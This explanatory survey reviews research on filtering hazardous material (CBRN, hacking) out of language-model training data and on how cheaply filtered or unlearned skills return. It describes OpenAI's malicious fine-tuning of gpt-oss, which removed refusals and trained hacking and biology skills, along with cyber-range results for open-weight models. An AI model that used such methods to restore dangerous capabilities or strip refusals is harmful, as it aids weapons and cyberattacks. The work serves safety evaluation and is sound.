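To measure the cost of a return, Marosi and Antal reintroduced all the check replies at different points in training. They counted the tokens a model needed before it gave legal replies 60% of its probability, then divided by the number that a new model of the same size needed. For a chess model with 64 million parameters, the cost fell steeply as training went on:

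| Training before the return | Cost compared with learning from scratch |
|---|---|
| 97 million tokens | 10.9% |
| 193 million tokens | 0.90% |
| 644 million tokens | 0.25% |

The last figure is about 270,000 tokens, compared with 110 million from scratch. Across all the chess models, the number of tokens needed at the most advanced point was at most 0.10–0.78% of the from-scratch number, or 3.1–7.5% if we include 50 preparatory steps that contained none of the withheld examples.

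A well-trained model might learn any new rule quickly, so Marosi and Antal also taught the models an arbitrary one. They scrambled the answers to checks in a fixed way. For example, wherever the right answer was to move the king to a certain square, the scrambled rule might always require the same unrelated pawn move. The two rules were about equally hard for new models to learn, but models already trained on chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the scrambled rule as the real one.

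In one small model, the real rule took about 0.8% as much training as learning from scratch, and the scrambled rule took about 10%. General training had therefore cut the amount needed for even an arbitrary rule by a factor of about 10, and the model's knowledge of chess cut it by a further factor of about 13 for the real rule.

The performance of a fully taught model at the same background loss best predicted how many tokens the never-taught model needed, as a share of those required from scratch. In chess, this share was about 30% when the fully taught model had just reached the 60% level, and the fitted relation gives roughly 2% when it had reached 80%. Each increase of 1 in the fully taught model's log odds cut the share about tenfold in chess and web text, and about fourfold in the molecular notation.

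The never-taught model's own score was almost useless for predicting how hard a subject would be to teach. Among 207 returns to models that scored close to the minimum, ranking by the fully taught model's performance put 85% of pairs in the right order of difficulty, while ranking by the never-taught model's score put 53% in order, barely better than chance. A developer who sees a near-zero score on a filtered subject would therefore need an unfiltered model at a similar stage of training to better estimate the difficulty.

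Training only a small set of added parameters or one of the upper layers was enough for models to learn to answer checks, although this took 1.3 to 7.4 times as many tokens as training the whole model. The models had evidently already learned most of what they needed from the rest of chess.

### Capitals and Rust at 7 billion parameters

Chess models are trained only on chess, so Marosi and Antal repeated the experiment with 7-billion-parameter models trained on web text. They first withheld the capitals of countries. Training skipped a capital's name wherever it appeared within 128 tokens after its country's name, but the skipped names stayed in the models' input. The models could also learn capitals from other passages, such as a travel article that mentions Paris before France.

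Marosi and Antal then returned the withheld examples at six points in two training runs. They measured how much training on them it took for the model to give the right capital an average probability of 20%, about half the probability the fully taught models reached by the end.

| Training steps before the return | Cost in the first run | Cost in the second run |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 to 4,096 (three returns) | Level not reached | Level not reached |
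| 5,793 | 15% | 22% |
| 8,192 | 11% | 12% |
| 12,817 | 1.8% | 1.1% |

A model trained from scratch needed 1.3 times as many tokens to learn a scrambled list, in which each country had another country's capital, as to learn the real one. When training started from the last point in the table, the scrambled list took 12 times as many tokens as the real one. The model had evidently picked up some of the real pairings from other text, so the result is evidence about partly learned facts and may not apply to a fact that appears only in the documents a filter removes.

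In the second 7-billion-parameter experiment, Marosi and Antal filtered out most documents about the programming language Rust, leaving 3% of the usual amount. The filtered model correctly predicted 52% of tokens that require knowledge of Rust, compared with 76% for the unfiltered model. They then continued training the filtered model on unfiltered text, in which Rust makes up about 0.2% of tokens.

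| Share of the gap closed | Tokens after the return | Tokens the unfiltered model had needed | Cost | Cost including Rust seen before the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 9.4 million | 450 million | 2.1% | 28% |
| Three quarters | 40 million | 1.2 billion | 3.4% | 13% |
| Nine tenths | 341 million | 2.59 billion | 13% | 18% |

The last column is higher because it includes the roughly 259,000 tokens of Rust that the filter missed, which is as much Rust as 117 million tokens of unfiltered text contain. The 28% is therefore all the Rust the filtered model had seen, of which only the 2.1% was additional Rust it needed after filtering.

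The ability to write working programs took much longer to recover. When the models wrote short Rust functions, 18% of the filtered model's attempts compiled, meaning they were valid enough to turn into a runnable program, compared with 45% of the unfiltered model's. After 63 million tokens of further training, three quarters of the gap in token prediction had closed, but the filtered model's compile rate had not improved, at 17%. It rose to 28% after 252 million tokens and 37% after 500 million. The unfiltered model, trained on the same additional text, was then at 41%. At that point, 6% of the filtered model's programs and 8% of the unfiltered model's passed tests of whether they did what they were meant to do.

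The 2.1% figure therefore understates how hard it was to recover the ability to write usable code. The medical experiments may also understate the difficulty, because they judged recovery by how well a model predicted research papers.

Twelve smaller models, trained without any documents on astronomy, Rust or Chinese, gave similar results for token prediction. Eleven closed half the gap with 1.9–7.5% as many tokens on the subject as an unfiltered model had needed. This percentage did not fall as model size increased from 20 million to 300 million parameters. Only one model closed three quarters of the gap during the short test.

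### Never taught, or taught and then suppressed

Marosi and Antal used the same chess setup to compare withholding a skill directly with removing it later. They removed the ability to answer checks from fully taught models by continuing training without the examples, by using gradient ascent, or by scrambling the model's activations as RMU does. They then trained these models on the missing examples, along with never-taught models that had the same background loss.

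Models that had never been taught the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens as models that had once had it, even when both started from the same probability of a legal reply. With only a tenth of the examples returned, 5 of 13 never-taught models reached the 60% level, compared with 51 of 52 models that had once had the skill. Half of those 52 had already recovered during the preparatory steps, before any of the examples returned.

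Some models recovered without retraining on the withheld examples. In models that had unlearned replies to check through gradient ascent, ordinary chess training that still left out those replies restored competence to 81–91% within 12 steps. The same training changed competence by less than 3 points in models that had never been taught the replies. O'Brien and colleagues found the same difference when training on unrelated Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but not filtering.

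The advantage of never teaching a skill was similar for the molecular notation, which took never-taught models 4 to 11 times as many tokens to learn as unlearned models. For matching verbs to their subjects in English, the advantage mostly disappeared, with ratios from 0.8 to 2.7. Unlearning had never brought models down to the never-taught level on this skill, and never-taught models learned it from very few tokens.

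An incomplete filter loses part of this protection. Small chess models that had kept 3% of the check replies needed only a quarter as much training once the withheld examples returned as models that had kept none. This estimate comes from just two such models, but its 95% interval is fairly narrow, from 21% to 31%. Leftover examples that barely affect a model's score can therefore greatly reduce the training needed to teach the skill.

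Related material also contributes to corpus support. In chess, a piece may be unable to move because it shields its own king, and a model can learn about king safety from such positions even when neither king is in check. Removing the training signal from these and similar positions reduced corpus support by 63%, while removing it from random groups of positions reduced support by 33% or 19%. A developer could weaken a trace by filtering neighboring subjects too, but that would also weaken knowledge the model is supposed to keep.

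### Reconciling the filtering studies

In Marosi and Antal's account of the medical results, as a normally trained model gets better at medicine, a filtered model with the same background loss falls further behind, because the rest of the corpus supplies a shrinking share of the full skill. That explains why filtering had a larger effect on larger models in Rathi and Radford's experiments. But better performance by the normally trained model also predicts that the filtered one will need less text to recover the skill. A filtered model can therefore have a large deficit and still recover with little text, because the deficit measures what it can do now, while the amount of text needed measures how much it still has to learn.

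Their explanation of the Deep Ignorance results is weaker. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still lagged after training on 300 million tokens of biology papers. Marosi and Antal note that this is only 0.055% of the amount used in those models' pretraining, whereas the Rust model trained on an amount equal to 13% of its own. But the biology papers were all on the missing subject, while only about 1.1 million of the Rust model's 500 million tokens were Rust. The biology models therefore saw far more relevant text and still did not catch up.

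Differences in what the two studies tested may explain more. The biology benchmark tests specific facts, many of which a model would not learn from other subjects, while predicting the next token of a Rust program often depends on patterns shared with other programming languages. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model also scored only 11 points above chance on the cloze test. If Marosi and Antal's finding about how much training a skill requires holds for biology, a skill that even the unfiltered model has barely learned should take a lot of training to teach.

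### From examples to rewards

All these skills returned through supervised training, which supplies the right answers. Reinforcement learning would depend on how often the models already produced those answers. The model that gave the right ring-closing digit a 0.04% chance reached 36% after two supervised updates. With reinforcement learning starting from the same 0.04%, at most about 0.6% of groups of 16 answers would contain a success. Answering checks in chess should be much easier to reinforce, because the models never taught to do this already gave legal replies nearly half their probability.

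Clay and colleagues showed how much the starting probability matters by training models to produce one exact film quotation, with a reward only for the complete quotation.

| Model | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.5% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 in 10,000 attempts | 0 in 10,000 attempts |

The 1.7-billion-parameter model reached nearly 50% with partial credit for similar wording. A memorized sentence is a poor proxy for a skill, and more training might have helped the models that started below 1%. Still, a few supervised examples would have taught any of these models the words directly.

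General progress makes reinforcement learning more effective in some settings, as it did for Shen and colleagues' chess models. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability to one of the model's top three choices, though it also reinforced wrong moves the model already favored. These models had learned from complete human games and then from worked puzzle solutions, so their training data left out no part of chess.

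Adding relevant pretraining data can help reinforcement learning more than making the model larger. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* compares these two ways of preparing a 1-billion-parameter model for reinforcement learning on competition mathematics. Making the model four times as large raised its scores before and after reinforcement learning, but didn't increase the gain from it. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics to the pretraining of the model at its original size made that gain much larger.

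The limit is clearer in general language models trained to play chess. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on chess puzzles. The prompt listed every legal move, and a chess program graded each choice, so even a wrong answer could earn partial credit. All the models leveled off at 25–30% of puzzles solved. None could reliably work out the position after a few given moves, and training them first on a stronger model's reasoning did not raise the limit. Hwang and colleagues suspect that pretraining included too little chess, but they did not control how much it included. Marosi and Antal's chess models, by contrast, had already learned the rest of the game and lacked only the ability to answer a check.

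Background loss may also be a worse guide for reinforcement learning than for supervised training on the withheld examples. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coverage Principle* that a model's average prediction error can poorly predict its later performance, and that the probability the model gives to good answers matters more. Two filtered models with equal background loss could therefore learn equally fast from examples but at very different speeds from rewards.

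Qu proposes measuring how often the model produces a complete solution, and whether it can do each step separately, before reinforcement learning starts. If it can't do some of the steps, Qu expects it to need supervised data first. Marosi and Antal's results suggest that a well-trained model would need little such data, but for a hazardous subject it would largely be the material the developer had filtered out.

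## What AI developers have reported about filtering large models

The controlled filtering experiments described so far used models with at most about 7 billion parameters, and in all of them the models regained the missing subject through text rather than rewards. Three companies have reported on filtering in their own models: Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. OpenAI applied reinforcement learning to a large filtered model, and Moonshot measured how much hacking skill remained after it removed the relevant data from the later stages of training. None of the three has published the most direct comparison, in which a large model is pretrained with and without a filter and both versions then get the same reinforcement learning.

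### Anthropic's 33%

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., August 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers pretrained pairs of models from scratch. One model in each pair trained on the full corpus, and the other trained on a corpus without the documents that a classifier had flagged as harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The team drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool, so both models trained on the same number of examples.

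For a model of medium size, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% relative reduction. The calculation counts only the points above the 25% expected from guessing:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model's lead over guessing was 2.9 percentage points, or one third, smaller than the other model's. Each score has a margin of 0.4 points, and within those margins the reduction would range from 25% to 41%.

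The model's lead was small to begin with. Always choosing the longest option would score above 33.7% on the biology part of WMDP, so the model had probably learned little about the subject. Calculated the same way, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed 46% of their unfiltered model's lead on the biology questions.

Scores on general knowledge, natural science, code and prose did not drop significantly. Mathematics scores were noisier, rising at some filter settings and falling at others.

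Chen and colleagues compared six classifiers on synthetic documents written by language models. The best one, which asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether a document was harmful, reached an F1 score of 0.96, and a much smaller model trained for the task reached 0.94. (F1 combines the share of harmful documents that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) Running Sonnet over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the team filtered with the small model and tried adding the Sonnet classifier as a second step. The two-step filter slightly raised the score on hazardous questions, which filtering is meant to lower. The team suspects that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones. If so, a high F1 score on synthetic documents is a poor guide to how well a filter will work.

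The experiment ended with the pretrained models. Chen's team did not test how much of the reduction further training or prompting could reverse, leaving that to future work, so the 33% describes the model's knowledge before any attempt to restore what filtering had removed.

### Why Anthropic came to rely on other safeguards

According to one participant in a later online discussion, Anthropic also removed some CBRN material from the training data of a commercial model, Claude Opus 4, hoping to keep it below the capability level that requires the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. The model was not conclusively below that level, and Anthropic released it in May 2025 with those safeguards. This account gives no score for an unfiltered Opus 4, so it doesn't show how much the filtering reduced the model's CBRN capabilities.

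Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, later explained on X why the company does not rely on filtering to guard against chemical and biological weapons. Wei called the idea unusually appealing because a model with no knowledge of a dangerous subject cannot help with it, even if someone jailbreaks the model or steals its weights. But removing only material directly about these weapons had relatively small effects on what the models could do. Removing more had mixed results, and Wei thought real progress would probably require cutting a very broad range of biology and chemistry, which would make the models much less useful to scientists.

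Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic had also tried filtering data that teaches this kind of research, but this did not give it enough assurance. It preferred classifiers that screen user requests and model answers, because a developer can update them when a new jailbreak appears. Wei thought filtering might still be useful for areas with little legitimate use and for papers on how developers control their AI systems.

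Kyle O'Brien, the lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, replied in a personal capacity that such reports from inside a company are useful but leave out what outsiders would need to judge them. O'Brien asked, for instance, whether Anthropic had used a simple blocklist or several stages of filtering, whether the tests were multiple-choice questions or realistic tasks designed by experts, and whether the company had run all these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. O'Brien also asked what had replaced the deleted documents. In O'Brien's project, adding more general biology in their place had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge.

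O'Brien also argued that if a few scientists benefit from the knowledge removed by filtering and the danger comes from the general public, a developer can pretrain one model on filtered data and then offer two versions of it. More than 99% of users would get the filtered version, which might be useful up to about the first year of a doctorate. Registered users, such as biologists, would get a version trained further on the missing material. Rathi and Radford suggested a similar arrangement.

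The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Wei was writing about models that Anthropic runs on its own computers. Anthropic can screen every conversation with those models, and an outsider can't retrain them without first stealing their weights. Open-weight models have neither protection, and O'Brien argues that this makes even imperfect filtering worth pursuing for them.

Wei's point about tools applies to both kinds of model. The Deep Ignorance models answered well when the right abstract was in the prompt, and a model that can search the web can find the abstract itself. Reinforcement learning that teaches a model to search can therefore weaken the protection from filtering without restoring any of the missing facts.

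### OpenAI attacks its own model

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters, in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous others could make the model, using a form of adversarial fine-tuning they call malicious fine-tuning (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

OpenAI had filtered the model's pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biology, by reusing a CBRN filter it had built for GPT-4o. It had also cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. The study is therefore the closest public case of reinforcement learning on a large model with filtered pretraining data, although it was meant to decide whether a release was safe, not to measure the effects of filtering.

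The team imagined an attacker who had expert staff and at least a million dollars' worth of computing but could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They gave a nearly finished version of gpt-oss additional reinforcement learning, using OpenAI's own methods. Part of this training rewarded the model for complying with requests it would normally refuse. For biology, the model also practiced relevant problems with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, it practiced solving hacking puzzles on a computer.

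OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss mainly with o3, a closed model it had rated below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model rated "High" would give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3 on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and beat it by one point on the fourth, a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge (practical know-how that people rarely write down). On four tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, its average score was close to o3's.

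The retrained model was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but not by much:

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers about biological threats | No clear difference from DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking |
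| Troubleshooting experiments from unpublished protocols | Clearly better than its competitors, as was the original gpt-oss |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |

Even these differences probably overstate gpt-oss's advantage, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other models. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not substantially advance them.

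### Refusals, web pages and weights

The retrained model's biology scores improved substantially, but only some of that improvement could come from recovered capabilities. On the test with long written answers, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer, and the retrained model scored above the expert baseline of 20%. Much of that increase must come from knowledge the original model already had.

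Wallace's team attributes most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to browsing, which leaves a smaller part for new skill or better recall. Researchers could isolate that part by comparing the model before and after the biology training, with refusals removed from both versions and the browser turned off. To learn how much of it made up for filtering, they would also need an unfiltered gpt-oss with the same training.

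The model remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after the team added training aimed at that weakness.

To estimate roughly how much halving the biology data had weakened gpt-oss, the researchers compared it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar scores on general tests. They expected o4-mini to do better in biology because OpenAI had not reduced its biology data in the same way. But after they trained o4-mini not to refuse, as they had with gpt-oss, the two models did about equally well. The researchers inferred that halving the data had no substantial effect, and that an attacker might therefore gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text.

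The first inference is sounder than the second. A model trained on half of a large dataset can still learn most of what it would from the whole, and half is far more than the few percent a strict filter leaves. The comparison also concerns the reduced datasets, not the CBRN filter, which removed a different and more dangerous kind of text. If that filter did keep certain facts out of gpt-oss, the model could still learn something from documents containing them. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that many harmful capabilities depend on combining knowledge about the world rather than on reasoning, and that restoring the filtered documents might achieve more than their reinforcement learning did.

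They also tried giving the model more attempts at multiple-choice questions and taking its most common answer, which did not help. This is weak evidence about whether traces of the capability remain, because voting hides rare successes. If a model picks the right option in 20% of its attempts and one wrong option in 50%, more attempts make the wrong option more likely to win the vote. Pass@k would count the same model as successful after a few attempts.

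Neither of the two main sources of improvement, removing refusals and browsing the web, helped much in the hacking experiment. The original model never refused the tasks. After training, the model chose not to browse in 74% of cases, and what it found on the web helped it make progress in only 4%. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. Training on successful solutions from a stronger model did no better.

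The team estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional puzzles if it had 367 attempts at each, so a lack of occasional successes does not explain why training helped so little. The model mostly failed for reasons that had little to do with hacking. It misjudged how long commands would take, made mistakes with its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work on long tasks, so a little more practice on 264 puzzles did not change much.

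### How the gpt-oss result has aged

OpenAI's verdict compared the model with those of August 2025, and even then o3 was not the most capable model in biology. OpenAI was already treating its ChatGPT agent, announced in July, as High capability in biology.

In cybersecurity, the comparison is now badly out of date. Every model OpenAI tested, including o3, failed all of OpenAI's cyber ranges unless it received hints. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. In 2026, British and American government testers ran Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, on a 32-step range that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 completed the full attack in one of ten attempts. According to NIST, the US standards agency, K3 reached step 17 on average,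 while the leading American models reached step 28.5. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, matched the most cyber-capable closed models released four months earlier.

General weaknesses held gpt-oss back, and general training has since reduced them. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* finds that K3 lags behind the best closed models more in working reliably through long operations and recovering from setbacks than in basic security knowledge. At the end of 2025, every model with public results scored zero on the long attack scenarios in one of Irregular's benchmarks, but K3 has now solved some of them.

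OpenAI's failure to improve gpt-oss at hacking is therefore weak evidence about a current model. Its biology result may be weak evidence too, because a model that searches better gains more from a browser, and one with more general knowledge may need fewer examples to learn a missing subject, as Marosi and Antal found with harmless skills. Wallace and colleagues also warned that when each release is judged by what it adds to existing models, several releases can each look harmless while together taking open-weight models to a dangerous level.

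### Moonshot removes the hacking data

Moonshot announced K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026 and published its weights in early November. To limit the model's skill at hacking, Moonshot removed security-related data from the training corpus and from the reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general coding material. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability."

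The model's history suggests that Moonshot filtered later stages of training, though "training corpus" could also mean the pretraining data. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects. According to the fuller account of the company's statement in Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training grew. It traced this to security tasks in reinforcement learning and to security content in mid-training, a stage in which developers continue pretraining on a more selective mixture of text, and it filtered both stages. Later training could still build on whatever K3 had learned about hacking in its original pretraining.

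Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test of recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and has to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives scores for four models:

| Model | Tasks solved |
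|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security data | 90.5% |

The filtering met Moonshot's stated aim in a narrow sense. K3.1 Pro would have beaten its open-weight rival on this test if it had been trained with the security data, but came second without it. The filtered version still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. The score rose by 47.7 points without the security data, compared with 57.2 points with it, so about five sixths of the improvement did not depend on the data that Moonshot removed.

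That fraction makes the filtering look somewhat weaker than it was, because scores near 100% have little room to rise. Removing the data doubled the share of unsolved tasks, from 9.5% to 19%. Maier explains that the model had three attempts at each task, which also narrows the gap. If K3 had three attempts too, and if all tasks were equally hard, the chance of solving a task in one attempt would be about 13% for K3, 43% for the released model and 54% for the version with security data. By that measure, nearly three quarters of the improvement remained.

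Two explanations fit these numbers. The additional training may have brought out hacking skills that K3 had learned in pretraining but rarely managed to use. Or it may have improved skills that hacking shares with ordinary programming, such as reading unfamiliar code, testing a guess and keeping track of a long task. Irregular's finding that K3 mostly lacked reliability fits both. Measuring how much each contributes would require a model whose pretraining data had also gone through a security filter. Moonshot changed mid-training and reinforcement learning together, so its figures also do not separate the effects of those two stages.

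The Decoder suggests that K3's training data may have had a different kind of gap. A US official has accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's models. Those answers would contain few good examples of exploits, because Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests. This would help explain why K3 scored 32.2% on a public benchmark of flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, while the leading American models scored 76.2%. If the accusation is true, K3 is an example of accidental filtering, and K3.1 Pro's later improvement shows that the filtering achieved little. But nobody outside Moonshot knows what K3's training data contained, and its hacking skill could lag behind for other reasons.

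Such scores depend heavily on which flaws are tested. K3 did not gain full control of the program in any of the same benchmark's 41 Chrome tasks, but it did so in a third of the tasks on Moonshot's test. The 81% is therefore not a general success rate against real software.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, in independent tests on three new cyber ranges, the released version of K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June 2026. Neither model completed the hardest range. This result is consistent with Moonshot's earlier statement that its model was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The filtering may have delayed some hacking skill in open-weight models, but K3.1 Pro is still the first open-weight model to reach this level.

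### A program runs in seconds, but cheese has to ripen

Computers can score many hacking tasks without human help by checking whether the program runs the attacker's code or, in a puzzle competition, whether the answer matches the hidden text. Some tests also record how far an attempt got. The benchmark of Chrome flaws tracks progress toward full control, and the 32-step network attack counts completed steps. Sun and colleagues' puzzle-solving model needed that kind of partial credit to get past a success rate of zero.

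Biology has no such checker for most practical work. A written plan for an experiment may look correct and still fail, and testing it takes materials, skilled people and time. The model that learned mathematics from a single problem made more than 1.5 million attempts at it. If a computer needs one second to check an answer, 100 computers can check that many in a little over four hours. If each answer were instead a recipe for a cheese that takes a month to ripen, and a dairy could test 100 at a time, testing that many would take 1,250 years.

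Developers therefore test models' biological knowledge with questions that have known answers. For one of OpenAI's tests, specialists with doctorates wrote down laboratory procedures that they had used and that could not be found online, then introduced errors for the model to diagnose. After quality checks, the test had 52 procedures with three questions each. On two of OpenAI's other biology tests, a language model grades the answers, and on one of those it uses a detailed marking guide.

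Training on such questions can strengthen facts that a model has partly learned, improve its reasoning about a described experiment and teach it what graders look for. It cannot show whether an untried procedure would work, and it depends on experts who already know the answers.

Reinforcement learning is likely to undo more of the effect of filtering in hacking than in biology. Much of the skill needed for hacking comes from ordinary programming, which no developer wants to remove, and a model can check for itself whether its attempts work. A model is less likely to learn the facts needed for biological work through practice, although it can get some of them from a search engine.

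Automatic checking does not guarantee progress, as OpenAI's hacking experiment showed. Some hacking skills are also much harder to test, such as escaping notice in a real company. The 32-step network had no active defenders, so a high score there doesn't mean that an intruder could do this. In biology, a computer can check the answers to some questions against a known result. Practice can improve a model's performance on those questions, even if it can't teach the model how to carry out an experiment.
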